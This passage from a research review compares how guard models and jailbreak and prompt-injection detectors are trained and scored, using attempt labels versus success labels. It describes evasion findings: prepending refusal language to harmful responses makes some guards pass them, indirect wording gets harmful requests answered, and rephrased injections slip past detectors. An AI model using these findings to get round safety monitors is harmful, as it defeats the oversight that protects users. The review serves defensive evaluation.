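| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with harmful-sounding words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

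Training on three wordings of the harmful requests alone raised recall to 98%, but the guard also began flagging harmless requests that were worded indirectly. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings cut those false positives from 16.1% to 1.1% and lowered recall to 89%. The guard still flagged some harmless requests because they contained harmful-sounding words. The last recipe roughly halved the rate of these false positives to 4.8%, which is still 12 times the original guard's rate.

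False positives increased more when Karne retrained Llama Guard 3. Training on both kinds of request in three wordings raised recall on answered requests from 5% to 91%, but it also raised the false positive rate on harmful-sounding words from 1.6% to 29.6%. The last training recipe reduced that rate to 13.3%.

Adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data is a common remedy for false positives, but here it lowered recall. When Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to the fourth recipe in the table, recall on the other benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, no better than the original guard's. When Karne added OR-Bench prompts to harmful requests that kept their original wording, recall on answered requests fell to about 4%. OR-Bench prompts are often indirect, and all of them are labeled safe, so the guard seems to have learned that indirect requests are safe.

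A style of wording needs to appear under both labels, or the detector learns to use it as a shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to vocabulary. Its training data pairs harmful requests about arson with legitimate ones about fire investigation that share words such as "accelerant", so the detector can't determine the label from the word alone.

The 89% probably overstates how well the retrained guard would do on unfamiliar attacks, because the same method produced the wordings for training and testing. The 55% on other benchmarks is a better guide. Even so, retraining the guard worked better than loosening its threshold. The original Qwen3Guard caught only 68% of the answered requests when its threshold was loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts.

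### Injections that work and injections that fail

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found no comparable gap for prompt injections. The study tested ProtectAI's DeBERTa-v3 detector and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2, with thresholds set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset's dataset. Each detector scored 210 documents with an injected instruction at the end. Sixty of the injections were meant to insert scams or misinformation, and 150 were meant to change the form of the output, for example by adding emoji or switching language. Biswas also gave every document to two Qwen 2.5 models without a detector to find out which injections worked.

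The injections succeeded 41% of the time on the larger Qwen model and 43% on the smaller one. For ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt-Guard, 39–44% of the attacks they missed succeeded, as did 37–46% of the attacks they caught. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in every comparison. The smaller Prompt-Guard caught only 11 of the 210 attacks, too few for a useful comparison.

These figures are success rates among missed and caught attacks, whereas Karne reports recall among refused and answered requests. Converting the injection results to recall makes the two sets of results comparable. For the two larger detectors, recall on failed injections was roughly 0.8 to 1.2 times recall on successful ones. In Karne's test with indirect wording, recall on refused requests was 1.1 to 6.4 times recall on answered ones.

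The detectors may have been no better at catching the weaker injections, but they still missed more than half of the working ones. On average, they also gave the attacks they missed almost no probability of being attacks. Biswas measures this with a severity score, *S*, which is the average of 1 − *d*(*x*) over the missed attacks, where *d*(*x*) is the probability the detector assigns to *x* being an attack. *S* was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it.

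That result is partly due to the thresholds, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, because any attack that scores below 0.004 contributes more than 0.996 to *S*. But the missed attacks had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007, generally well below the threshold, so sending borderline cases to a human reviewer would catch few of them.

A detector's overall calibration error can be low even when its scores on attacks are badly wrong. Calibration error measures the gap between a detector's probabilities and how often attacks occur. On scam and misinformation injections, the larger Prompt-Guard had a calibration error of 0.062 over all documents but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test had 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks, so correct scores on the harmless ones kept the overall error low.

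### Why the two studies differ

The most likely explanation is that the attacks fail for different reasons. A harmful request fails when the target model's safety training leads it to refuse, which depends partly on how harmful the request sounds. An injection can fail because the model ignores the instruction or can't carry it out. Instructions to add emoji succeeded every time on both Qwen models. In a smaller test on one of them, instructions to write backwards or in cipher each worked only once in 13 tries. Neither result has much to do with whether the instruction sounds harmful.

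The injection detectors relied partly on harmful content. The larger Prompt-Guard missed 22% of the scam and misinformation injections but 69% of those that changed the form of the output. However, harmful content was a poor guide to whether an attack worked. In a subset of 91 injections, about 42% of those with harmful content succeeded, compared with 37% of the others. Both studies are therefore consistent with detectors that respond to harmful-sounding text. Gemma's refusals also depended on whether the text sounded harmful, but the Qwen models' failures to follow injections did not.

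The attack sets also differ in how they vary wording. Karne compares versions of the same request, while Biswas mainly compares different injections whose wording is fixed. In a separate experiment, a language model rephrased the 91 injections to lower the detectors' scores. The larger Prompt-Guard then missed 99% of them, up from 59%, but the injections' success rate fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. In Karne, by contrast, softer wording made harmful requests more likely to get an answer.

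The two studies' results are closer than the largest ratios suggest. WildGuard's ratio of 1.4 and gpt-oss-safeguard's 1.1 are close to the range for injections, and a sample of 210 injections could be too small to reveal a modest gap. Neither study ran the same detectors on both kinds of attack, so the detectors could also account for some of the difference.

### What speaks for attempt labels

Karne's retraining shows that a detector trained on attempt labels can catch most of the requests a model would answer, if the training prompts are varied enough. Success labels might do better still, but they take more work to collect. Finding out which versions of the 647 requests Gemma answers meant generating and judging 15,528 responses, eight for each of three versions of every request. An attempt label takes one judgment per request, and it still applies to any rewording that keeps the intent.

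Attempt labels also stay the same when the target model changes, but at least 142 of the 647 success labels would differ between Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests, and Gemma, which answered 340. A developer who sells one guard to many customers may not know which target models it will protect.

Attempt labels also provide more positive examples. All 647 requests in their original wording are positive under the attempt label, but only 60 are positive under Gemma's success label. With so few positives, a detector could easily learn accidental features of those 60 requests.

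An attempt detector can block a prompt before the target model produces any output, which saves the compute needed for a response and avoids the risk that a user sees part of it. Some developers, including Google with Gemini, have built activation probes for production use. But many of the prompts an attempt detector blocks would have drawn a safe response. Without fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 caught 73% of the harmful exchanges in Mishra and colleagues' test set from the prompt alone, but only 5% of the exchanges it flagged were harmful.

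Karne argues that catching a request adds nothing if the model would refuse it anyway, but this is true only if the refusal is reliable. Eight refusals are limited evidence of that, because a model that complies with a request 5% of the time has a 66% chance of refusing it eight times in a row. Gemma would probably answer some of the "refused" requests for a user who kept trying, so a detector that flags those requests is useful.

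## What does a detector learn from labels of harmful output?

A detector trained on success labels learns what separates an answered attack from a refused one. If it can read the response, the easiest difference to learn is whether the model refused. Several guard models rely so heavily on refusal language that adding it to a harmful response can make them label the response safe. If the detector can read only the prompt, it has to learn which prompts a particular target model answers, which works fairly well for familiar attack methods and much less well for new ones.

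### Refusals as a sign of safety

Feng and colleagues audited WildGuardMix and GR-Train, two training sets that label responses for both refusal and harm. GR-Train is the training data for GuardReasoner, a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
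| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful", as are all but 114 of the 19,750 in GR-Train. A detector could therefore call every refusal safe and everything else harmful, without judging the content, and match 89% of the WildGuardMix labels in the table and 93% of the GR-Train labels. Only the remaining examples, mostly harmless compliance, would require it to learn more than how to recognize a refusal.

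The imbalance comes partly from how developers collect responses. They often get the safe ones from a safety-trained model, which tends to refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful ones from a model without safety training.

The zero in the table also results partly from WildGuardMix's labeling rules, which count a response that refuses and then helps anyway as compliance. Some of the 8,341 harmful responses may therefore contain refusal language. The audit counted labels rather than phrases, so it doesn't show how many do.

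### Adding refusal language to harmful responses

Feng and colleagues tested whether guard models had learned this shortcut by adding one sentence to the start of each of the 282 harmful responses in their version of the WildGuardMix test set. They tried three sentences that expressed a refusal and three that did not. The last two columns of the table give the share of harmful responses that a guard originally flagged but passed after at least one of the three additions.

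| Guard | Training data | Harmful responses flagged originally | Passed after adding a refusal | Passed after adding other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | Aegis 2.0 with added reasoning | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

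Adding refusal language to harmful responses changed WildGuard's verdict on 37.72% of them, compared with 0.71% when other text was added. WildGuard had flagged only 67% of the harmful responses before the addition, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. For the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0, refusal language had little more effect than other added text.

More complete refusals changed more of WildGuard's verdicts: 4.63% for an abbreviated refusal, 21.35% for a full sentence, and 37.72% for a full sentence with an apology. Refusals in the middle or at the end of a response also changed verdicts, but only about half as many on this test set.

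WildGuard separately predicts whether a response is a refusal. In about 38% of the cases where an added refusal changed its harm verdict, that prediction did not switch from compliance to refusal. This suggests that the refusal language sometimes affected WildGuard's judgment of harm directly, rather than by making it mistake the whole response for a refusal.

Target models produce responses that mix refusal language with harmful help without anyone editing them. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) checked 39 replies that contained a standard refusal phrase, all to harmful requests framed as having a legitimate purpose. A model labeler judged only 17 to be real refusals. In many of the others, the target model apologized and then gave partial help. A guard that relies on refusal language is likely to do worst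 on replies like these.

### What the comparison between guards cannot prove

The results fit the idea that training on more varied safe responses helps keep a detector from treating every response without a refusal as harmful. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that go beyond refusal by offering other help, explaining the harm or changing the subject. These examples make the absence of a refusal a less reliable sign of harm, so a detector trained on them should rely more on the content.

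However, the guards also differ in their starting models, their other training examples and sometimes their size, and any of these could affect the result. Size seems to matter. In the three families that Feng and colleagues tested at two sizes, the smaller guard failed more often, by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points. They did not retrain any guard on altered data. Training the same model on WildGuardMix with and without more varied safe responses would be a better test of the explanation.

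The shortcut also appears in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Adding refusals changed 6–18% of verdicts for two sizes of each guard, while adding other text changed 4–5%. The developers have not disclosed their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it has the same imbalance.

### Repairing the shortcut

Feng and colleagues removed much of the shortcut without retraining the guards. For each guard, they collected up to 300 cases in which an added refusal had changed a correct verdict. They then searched for the internal components (attention heads and neurons) responsible for the change, while trying to preserve the guard's behavior on ordinary refusals and compliant responses. They permanently switched off the components they identified, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of those searched.

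Adding a refusal to a harmful response can make a guard stop flagging it. Across seven guards, the repair reduced the average share of harmful responses missed this way from 16.39% to 3.44%. WildGuard's share fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, but GuardReasoner 1B's was still 11.70%. The researchers left out the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0, which already made few of these errors. The repair also worked on responses from BeaverTails, which the researchers had not used to choose the components, and on refusals in the middle or at the end of a response.

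After the repair, the guards' average recall on unmodified responses rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, while their average F1 score barely changed. Precision must therefore have fallen, so the repaired guards probably raise more false alarms. The main tests used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so they don't show how well the repair works against other wordings.

### The model that wrote the responses

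A detector that reads responses can also learn to use the writing style of the models in its training data as a cue. In the corpus that Mishra and colleagues built from seven target models, the three Gemma models produced 43% of the responses but about 65% of the harmful ones. A detector trained on that corpus could lower its loss by treating Gemma's style as a weak sign of harm. This would help on test responses from the same seven models, but it could also make the detector flag harmless Gemma responses and miss harmful responses from other models.

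Such accidents are more likely because successful jailbreaks are rare. Mishra and colleagues trained on 29,710 exchanges, of which only about 1,100 were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning did not work well with so few harmful examples, so they compared six remedies, such as repeating those examples or giving them more weight in the loss, and found that none was best for every classifier.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that guard models' F1 scores and calibration errors on responses to jailbreaks varied considerably with the model that wrote the responses. Guards trained on responses from a wider range of models, including WildGuard, were more robust to this variation than those trained on responses from one model or family. This comparison is also between different guards, so the range of models may not be the only reason.

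A guard's reliability depends on the pairing of guard and target model, not only on how hard the target model's responses are to judge. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) collected eight models' responses to 6,795 harmful queries that came with retrieved documents. It kept each response fixed and checked whether a guard's verdict changed when the guard was also given the documents. Responses from gemma-7b-it produced the fewest changes with Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most with gpt-oss-20b.

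*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) argues that a guard's sensitivity to the wording of responses is a more basic weakness than its vulnerability to deliberate attacks, because it has to handle natural variation in wording before it can withstand an attacker.

### The same prompt with opposite labels

The problem is different for a detector that reads only the prompt, because success labels can give it the same text with opposite labels. Suppose such a detector trained on the success labels of all seven models in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues. If a prompt drew harmful responses from *k* of the seven models, the detector would see it *k* times as a positive and 7 − *k* times as a negative. With *d* for the probability that the detector gives the prompt, its average loss on that prompt would be

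−(*k*/7) ln *d* − (1 − *k*/7) ln(1 − *d*).

The training loss for a prompt is lowest when the detector's score *d* equals *k*/7, where *k* is the number of the seven models that the prompt breaks. The detector would therefore learn how many of these models a prompt breaks. Of the 509 prompts that broke at least one model, 491 have both labels because they broke some models but not others. For the 159 that broke exactly one, the ideal score is 1/7, or about 0.14. A detector that gave them this score and used a threshold of 0.5 would pass all 159, even when the prompt is sent to the one model that answers it.

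Training on labels from a single target model removes this conflict, but similar prompts can still have opposite labels. In Karne's experiment, Gemma refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered at least one softer version of each. If prompts were labeled by whether they succeeded against Gemma, the blunt version would be negative and the softer version it answered would be positive, although both ask for the same thing.

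Karne's 647 requests, each written in three wordings, give 1,941 prompts. Gemma answered 423 of them, and 80% of those are indirect. A prompt detector trained on these output labels could learn to treat blunt wording as a sign of safety. A detector trained on the attempt labels in common datasets could learn the opposite, because the harmful prompts in those datasets are usually blunt.

Karne did not train a detector this way, so this is a prediction from the labels. If it is right, the detector would suit Gemma, which refuses nearly all the blunt requests anyway. But the detector would have learned to let openly harmful requests through, so it could fail badly with a target model that answers them.

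Labels can also conflict by chance, because a model's responses to the same prompt vary from run to run. A developer could reduce these conflicts by training the detector on the share of runs in which an attack succeeds rather than on a single yes-or-no outcome, but this requires a record of repeated responses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers keep every prompt and response in order, including failed attempts, and report how many responses each attack was allowed.

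### Predicting success from the prompt

Whether a jailbreak will succeed is partly predictable before the model answers. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They ran the attempts on five open-weight models and used HarmBench's judge to label each response. The median success rate of the attack methods ranged from 2% to 26% across the models.

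They then trained probes on each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any output. The training and test sets included every attack method and had equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The probes predicted success with more than 80% accuracy on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two.

Accuracy was much lower on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers left one attack method out of training and tested on it, average accuracy was 41–64% on four of the models, depending on the type of probe. It was 74–79% on Ministral 8B, which they describe as lacking explicit safety training. The probes did worse than guessing on some of the omitted methods.

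An earlier version of the paper, by Kirch, Field and Casper, helps to explain the gap. It studied only Gemma 7B, for which a linear probe reached 93% accuracy and a small neural network 87%. On attack methods left out of training, with successes and failures again balanced, their average accuracy fell to 64% and 59%.

Much of the high accuracy could come from recognizing the attack method. On Gemma, one method succeeded 83% of the time and another 66%, while the median was 4%. Based on the paper's success rates, a classifier could reach about 78% accuracy on the balanced data without using the individual request, by predicting success for the nine most effective methods and failure for the rest. The linear probe reached 93%, so it had learned more than this, but knowledge of the methods in the training data would help little with a new one.

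The balanced test set also makes the probe look more precise than it would be in use. The linear probe detected 94% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of failed ones. About 1,100 of the 10,800 attempts seem to have succeeded on Gemma. At that rate, only about 54% of the prompts it flagged would be successful attacks, and ordinary harmless prompts could add false alarms.

The probes found information that affects the models' behavior, so they had learned more than how to identify an attack method. In the 2025 paper, Kirch and colleagues used the probes to alter the five models' activations while the models responded to 100 plain harmful requests. Without any change, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Compliance rose to 41.0% when the researchers pushed the activations towards what one type of probe associated with success, and fell to 4.8% when they pushed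 the other way.

A developer could use such a probe to predict whether a known attack will work on a known model. But a new attack method would probably require new examples, and a new target model would require new labels and a new probe, because the probe takes the target model's activations as input.

### No direct comparison of the two labels

No published study appears to have trained the same detector on the same conversations, once with attempt labels and once with success labels. The evidence on what detectors learn from each type of label therefore comes from studies that also differ in their prompts, detectors or target models.

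Working with 15 open-weight models, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar built two versions of a detector called Latent Guard, each from a different kind of label. One version compared each prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The other compared them with the averages for prompts that the target model had refused and prompts that it had answered.

The researchers tested these detectors on reworded prompts. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the target model refused. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts that the detectors caught, as a range over several training sets.

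| Where the detector reads the activations | Harm labels | Refusal labels |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's request | 22–24% | 26% |
| Just before the reply | 43–44% | 40–44% |

The results here depended heavily on where the activations were read and only slightly on the choice of label. Activations just before the reply reflect the model's decision to refuse, and both versions of the detector detected it.

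This is not a direct comparison of attempt and success labels. The two versions differed in their training prompts as well as their labels. The refusal labels came from a search for standard phrases. When a model labeler checked 135 "answered" replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. The detectors also flagged prompts that the model seemed likely to refuse, whereas a detector trained on success labels should flag harmful prompts that the model seems likely to answer.

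The same study does show that labels can change how closely a detector follows its target model. For two models A and B, take the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π(A, B) be the AUROC with which A's detector predicts A's refusals on those prompts. The researchers calculate

Π = π(A, B) + π(B, A) − 1.

Π is 0 if both detectors give each prompt the same score, because every prompt that A refused is one that B answered. Π is positive when each detector follows its own model's decisions. For linear probes that read activations just before the reply, Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12 as the number of training examples with harm labels rose from 100 to 2,000 per class. The share of harmful prompts they detected also fell from 40% to 30%. Training on more harm labels made the probes less dependent on the target model's decision, which had been helping them detect harm.

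The data in Ghosh and colleagues' Aegis 2.0 experiment are more closely matched, because both guards trained on the same conversations. But one guard's response labels came from the vote on the whole conversation, which is only roughly an attempt label.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers only on response labels, but their seven-model corpus could also be used to compare training on response labels directly with training on attempt labels. A fair test of attempt labels would need to separate the corpus's many prompt injections from its requests for harmful content.

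## How does the treatment of failed attempts change a test score?

A test set for jailbreak detectors usually contains benign chats, successful attacks and failed attacks. Testers can count the failed attacks as positives, count them as negatives, or drop them. This choice can change a detector's precision from 89% to 13% even though the detector flags the same prompts.

### One detector, three sets of scores

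Suppose a test set has 1,000 benign chats and 100 attacks, of which 20 succeed and 80 fail. A detector flags 12 of the successes, 68 of the failures and 10 of the benign chats.

| Failed attempts | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as positives | 80/100 = 80% | 80/90 = 89% | 10/1,000 = 1% |
| Counted as negatives | 12/20 = 60% | 12/90 = 13% | 78/1,080 = 7.2% |
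| Dropped | 12/20 = 60% | 12/22 = 55% | 10/1,000 = 1% |

Recall is highest when failed attempts are labeled positive, because this detector catches 85% of them but only 60% of successful attempts. Karne found the same pattern for harmful requests. Labeling failed attempts negative sharply lowers precision, because the detector's 68 flags on them count as false alarms even though they are real attacks.

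A detector that is perfect under one labeling rule can score badly under another. Suppose a test set contains 100 attacks, 20 of which succeed. A detector that flags all 100 attacks and no benign chats has a precision of only 20% if failed attempts are labeled negative. If they are labeled positive, a detector that flags only the 20 successful attacks has a recall of only 20%.

Recall is the same whether testers drop failed attempts or count them as negatives, and the false positive rate is the same whether they drop them or count them as positives. Precision is different under each of the three rules.

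Recall on all attempts may reveal very little about recall on successes. Let *R* be the share of all attempts that a detector catches and *q* the share of attempts that succeed. The detector's recall on successes must then lie between

(*R* − (1 − *q*)) / *q* and *R* / *q*,

with 0 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. In the example, *R* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, so the limits are 0 and 1. A recall of 80% on attempts is therefore compatible with catching every successful attack or none of them. The lower limit rises above zero only when *R* is greater than 1 − *q*.

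AUROC depends on the rule as well. Let *A*(S, B) be the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random benign chat, *A*(F, B) the chance that a random failure does, and *A*(S, F) the chance that a random success outscores a random failure. For the example, AUROC is

- 0.2 *A*(S, B) + 0.8 *A*(F, B) with failures as positives,
- (1,000 *A*(S, B) + 80 *A*(S, F)) / 1,080 with failures as negatives,
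- *A*(S, B) with failures dropped.

If the three chances were 0.90, 0.98 and 0.30, AUROC would be 0.96 with failures as positives, 0.86 with failures as negatives and 0.90 with failures left out. With 100 benign chats instead of 1,000, the AUROC with failures as negatives would fall to 0.63, and the other two would not change.

### A benchmark of attempts and a monitor for successes

Piet and colleagues report results for all jailbreak attempts and for the successful ones alone. Their benchmark contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for prompts that worked. The researchers drew ten a day from a pool of 76 exploits, favoring those with many votes or rapidly rising vote counts.

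The other 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, whose labels the researchers found too inaccurate for training detectors. They started with 2,674 distinct prompts that JailbreakHub marks as jailbreaks. Using keywords, they removed 1,036 single-purpose prompts, mostly long role-plays meant to produce explicit stories. They then searched for phrases typical of reusable jailbreaks, found 318 candidates, and confirmed 223 by hand. They sorted the remaining 1,320 by hand and kept 715. Only about a third of JailbreakHub's positives remained. The rest included harmful requests without a jailbreak, harmless or borderline prompts, and instructions for using a prompt.

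Of the JailbreakHub prompts that passed this review, 866 had no payload and 72 had one. The researchers gave each of the 866 templates its own harmful request from BeaverTails or one of two other collections. They did not require a model to answer the resulting prompts, so the benchmark's positives are attempts that may or may not succeed, although JailbreakChat users tend to vote for ones that work.

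Their blocking detector is a small Llama model that reads only the prompt. They fine-tuned it on the first month of labeled data, then retrained it every week on its own predictions. It caught 99.7% of attempts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Without the weekly retraining, it caught 95.8%.

The monitor works in three steps:

1. A moderation service checks the target model's response, and the monitor continues only if the response is harmful.
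2. A language model separates the exploit from the payload.
3. The monitor combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a model. It flags the prompt if the responses cover at least five kinds of harm.

Counting kinds of harm helps exclude single-purpose prompts, because if the model ignores the new requests and keeps answering the old one, all ten responses show the same kind of harm.

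At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all attempts. The second figure is lower because the first step discards every attempt that got a harmless response. Dividing 81.5% by 95.9% gives the share of attempts that succeeded against the target model, Mistral 7B, which is about 85%.

The paper's summary table lists a miss rate of 4.1% for the monitor and 0.2% for the blocking detector, but the first covers only successful jailbreaks and the second covers all attempts. The monitor's rate for all attempts and the blocking detector's rate for successes can be calculated from figures elsewhere in the paper, including the finding that 57% of the attempts the blocking detector missed drew a harmful response.

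| Miss rate at 1% false positives | All attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking detector | 0.2% | about 0.1% |
| Monitor | 18.5% | 4.1% |

The blocking detector is better on either basis, so the mismatch does not change the ranking here. But it makes the gap between the monitor and the blocking detector look much smaller than it is on all attempts.

Piet and colleagues report detection rates for both successful attacks and all attempts on two kinds of attack missing from the benchmark. On AutoDAN prompts, the monitor caught 51% of successes and 40% of all attempts, while the blocking detector caught 10% and 9%. On GCG prompts, the monitor caught 79% and 59%, while the blocking detector caught 14% and 12%. The monitor did clearly better on these unfamiliar attacks whether or not failed attempts were counted.

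### Failed attempts in the benign pool

The benign prompts come from WildChat, which also contains some attacks. To find them, Piet and colleagues ran every prompt through Mistral, used OpenAI's moderation service to flag toxic responses, and read the 1,200 prompts whose responses were flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks and relabeled them.

This check finds only jailbreaks that drew toxic output. An attack that Mistral refused would have stayed in the pool as a benign prompt, and flagging it would count as a false positive. The benchmark may therefore label some failed attempts as negatives, even though it labels the known ones as positives.

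The number of failed attacks left among the benign prompts is probably small. If attacks in WildChat succeeded as often as those in the benchmark, about 10 failed ones would remain in addition to the 54 that the researchers found. There could be more, because the benchmark favors popular exploits. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector may flag only about 20 of the 19,650 benign prompts, so 10 hidden attacks could account for half of those flags. The retrained detector's score can't have dropped much, since it still caught 99.7% of attempts, but the score of a detector that had not trained on this pool could drop more.

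### Is it an error to miss a failed attempt?

Piet and colleagues leave their blocking detector "free to classify" failed attempts either way, because the target model already resists them.

SusFactor is a prompt-reading detector from 0DIN, a company that pays security researchers for attacks on commercial language models. In the *SusFactor* paper, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues call it "methodologically unsound" to label failed attempts as benign, because a failed jailbreak still contains harmful content that a good detector should flag. Under that label, a correct flag counts as a false positive. *Granite Guardian* (2024), the paper on IBM's guard model, similarly counts prompts with adversarial intent as jailbreak risks even if they produce no harmful output.

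Under both positions, a blocking detector that flags a failed attempt has made no error. They differ on whether letting the attempt through is an error. Piet and colleagues' rule corresponds to dropping failed attempts from the test, since neither verdict should affect the score. Under Silverstein and colleagues' argument, failed attempts would count as positives, since a good detector should flag them.

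Each team scored its detector in a way that fits the other team's argument. Piet and colleagues counted failed jailbreak attempts that their blocking detector missed as errors when calculating its headline recall. Silverstein and colleagues excluded failed attempts.

The objection to labeling failed attempts as benign is strongest for detectors that read only the prompt and for attacks that state the harmful request openly. It does not apply to a monitor that can read the response and looks for successful jailbreaks. Such a monitor should not flag a refused attack, and counting failed attempts as negatives tests whether it does.

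Piet and colleagues tolerate a detector missing failed attempts, but this depends on the same exploit failing again. They also combined each exploit with ten harmful requests that the monitor had not used. Some exploits that had first produced harmless output were weak, but others worked on many of the new requests. The original requests paired with those exploits may have been too mild to produce a harmful answer. Letting such a prompt through does no harm that time, but the same exploit could succeed with the next request.

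### How SusFactor was tested

Silverstein and colleagues took four sets of attacks from JailbreakBench's archive: one from GCG, one from PAIR, and two from DSN, of which one targeted Vicuna and the other Llama 2. DSN, like GCG, adds an optimized string to a plainly worded request, while PAIR has a language model rewrite the request as fluent text, often with a fictional or academic excuse. Each set covered 100 goals, making 400 possible attacks, and JailbreakBench records 338 of them as successful. Those 338 became the positives, and 100 harmless requests from the same benchmark became the negatives.

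The team applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector that gives a score and used the built-in verdict of the others. The table shows four of the six detectors. The paper calls the miss rate "attack success rate", although the test used no target model.

| Detector | Successful attacks missed | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.1% | 23.0% |
| SusFactor | 12.1% | 9.0% |
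| Prompt Guard 2 | 23.7% | 4.0% |

Counting the 62 excluded attacks as negatives could raise SusFactor's false positive rate from 9% to about 39%. That assumes SusFactor would flag them as often as it flagged the successes (87.9%), which would add about 54 false positives. This potential increase supports the team's decision not to label the excluded attacks benign.

Dropping failed attempts also changes the score, because it changes the mix of attacks. The miss rates for each method imply that 69 of the PAIR attacks succeeded, compared with 94 or 95 in each DSN set. Prompt Guard 2 missed about 80% of successful PAIR attacks and 2% of successful DSN attacks. If it missed failed and successful attacks equally often within each method, its overall miss rate would be about 27.5% on all 400 attacks, compared with 23.7% for successful attacks alone. SusFactor's miss rate would barely change, since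 it missed between 11.6% and 12.6% of the attacks in every set.

The test does not show whether SusFactor misses successful jailbreaks more often than failed ones. JailbreakBench's records are public, so running SusFactor on the other 62 prompts would be an easy way to find out.

Silverstein and colleagues also tested SusFactor on WildGuardMix's test set, where it missed 25.6% of the harmful prompts, about twice its miss rate on the successful attacks. Prompt Guard 2 missed 72.4%, about three times its rate on the successful attacks. This set differs from the successful attacks in content as well as in label, because it includes plain harmful requests, and Prompt Guard 2 mainly looks for attack techniques. Readers therefore can't tell from the miss rates how much of each increase is due to the label.

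SusFactor's training data included 3,426 attacks that researchers had submitted to 0DIN, about 5% of the total. A version trained without them missed 262 of the 338 successful attacks, compared with 41 for the version trained with them. The submitted attacks had probably worked on a commercial model, but the result is only weak evidence for training on successes. Most of the additional misses were GCG and DSN attacks, which the team says the public training data covered poorly, and the comparison used only one training run for each version.

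Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be about 97% in this test because 77% of the prompts are attacks. In a post about the paper, 0DIN calculates that SusFactor's precision would be 50% if attacks made up 9.3% of traffic, and about 9% if they made up 1%. These figures assume that every prompt is either an attack that counts or a benign one. An operator can't drop failed attempts from live traffic, so precision will depend on whether the operator counts alerts on failed attempts as correct.

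### Harmless outputs as detections

Some tests count every attack that ends without harmful output as a success for the defence. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) uses this scoring for a system that tries to disrupt jailbreaks while the target model is running. The system estimates at each layer how likely the prompt is to be a jailbreak and skips the layers where the estimate is above 0.7. The test used 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 benign ones.

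The researchers counted a true positive when a jailbreak prompt led to a harmless or garbled response, and a false negative when it led to a harmful one. The system had 78 true positives and 22 false negatives, and 94 of the benign prompts still received a normal answer.

A model that refused every attack would score 100 true positives under this rule, even without a detector. Kadali and Papalexakis reduced this problem by using a version of Llama 3.1 with its safety behavior removed, to keep the model's own refusals separate from the system's effect. But they do not report how many of the 100 prompts drew harmful output when the system was off. If all 100 did, the system stopped 78% of successful attacks. If only 50 did, it stopped at most 28 of them, or 56%, because 22 still got through.

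This baseline matters because the prompts come from the collection behind JailbreakHub, in which Piet and colleagues found that most reusable jailbreaks had no payload. Many of the test prompts may therefore have contained no harmful request for the model to answer. The comparison between two versions of the system is more reliable because both were tested on the same prompts. The version that skipped whole layers had 78 true positives, and the one that skipped only the attention components had 61.

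The survey by Wang and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by reporting the share of attacks that get past the detector (the pass rate) beside the attack success rate, which also requires harmful output. For a detector that reads prompts, the two are related by

attack success rate = *q* × (1 − recall on successes),

provided that the attacks stay the same when the detector is added. In the worked example, the attack success rate is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, while the pass rate is 20%. A report that "92% of attacks failed" would be true, but 80% would have failed with no detector at all.

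The table gives Wang and colleagues' averages over nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response the highest of five harm scores.

| Detector | Attack success rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | n/a |
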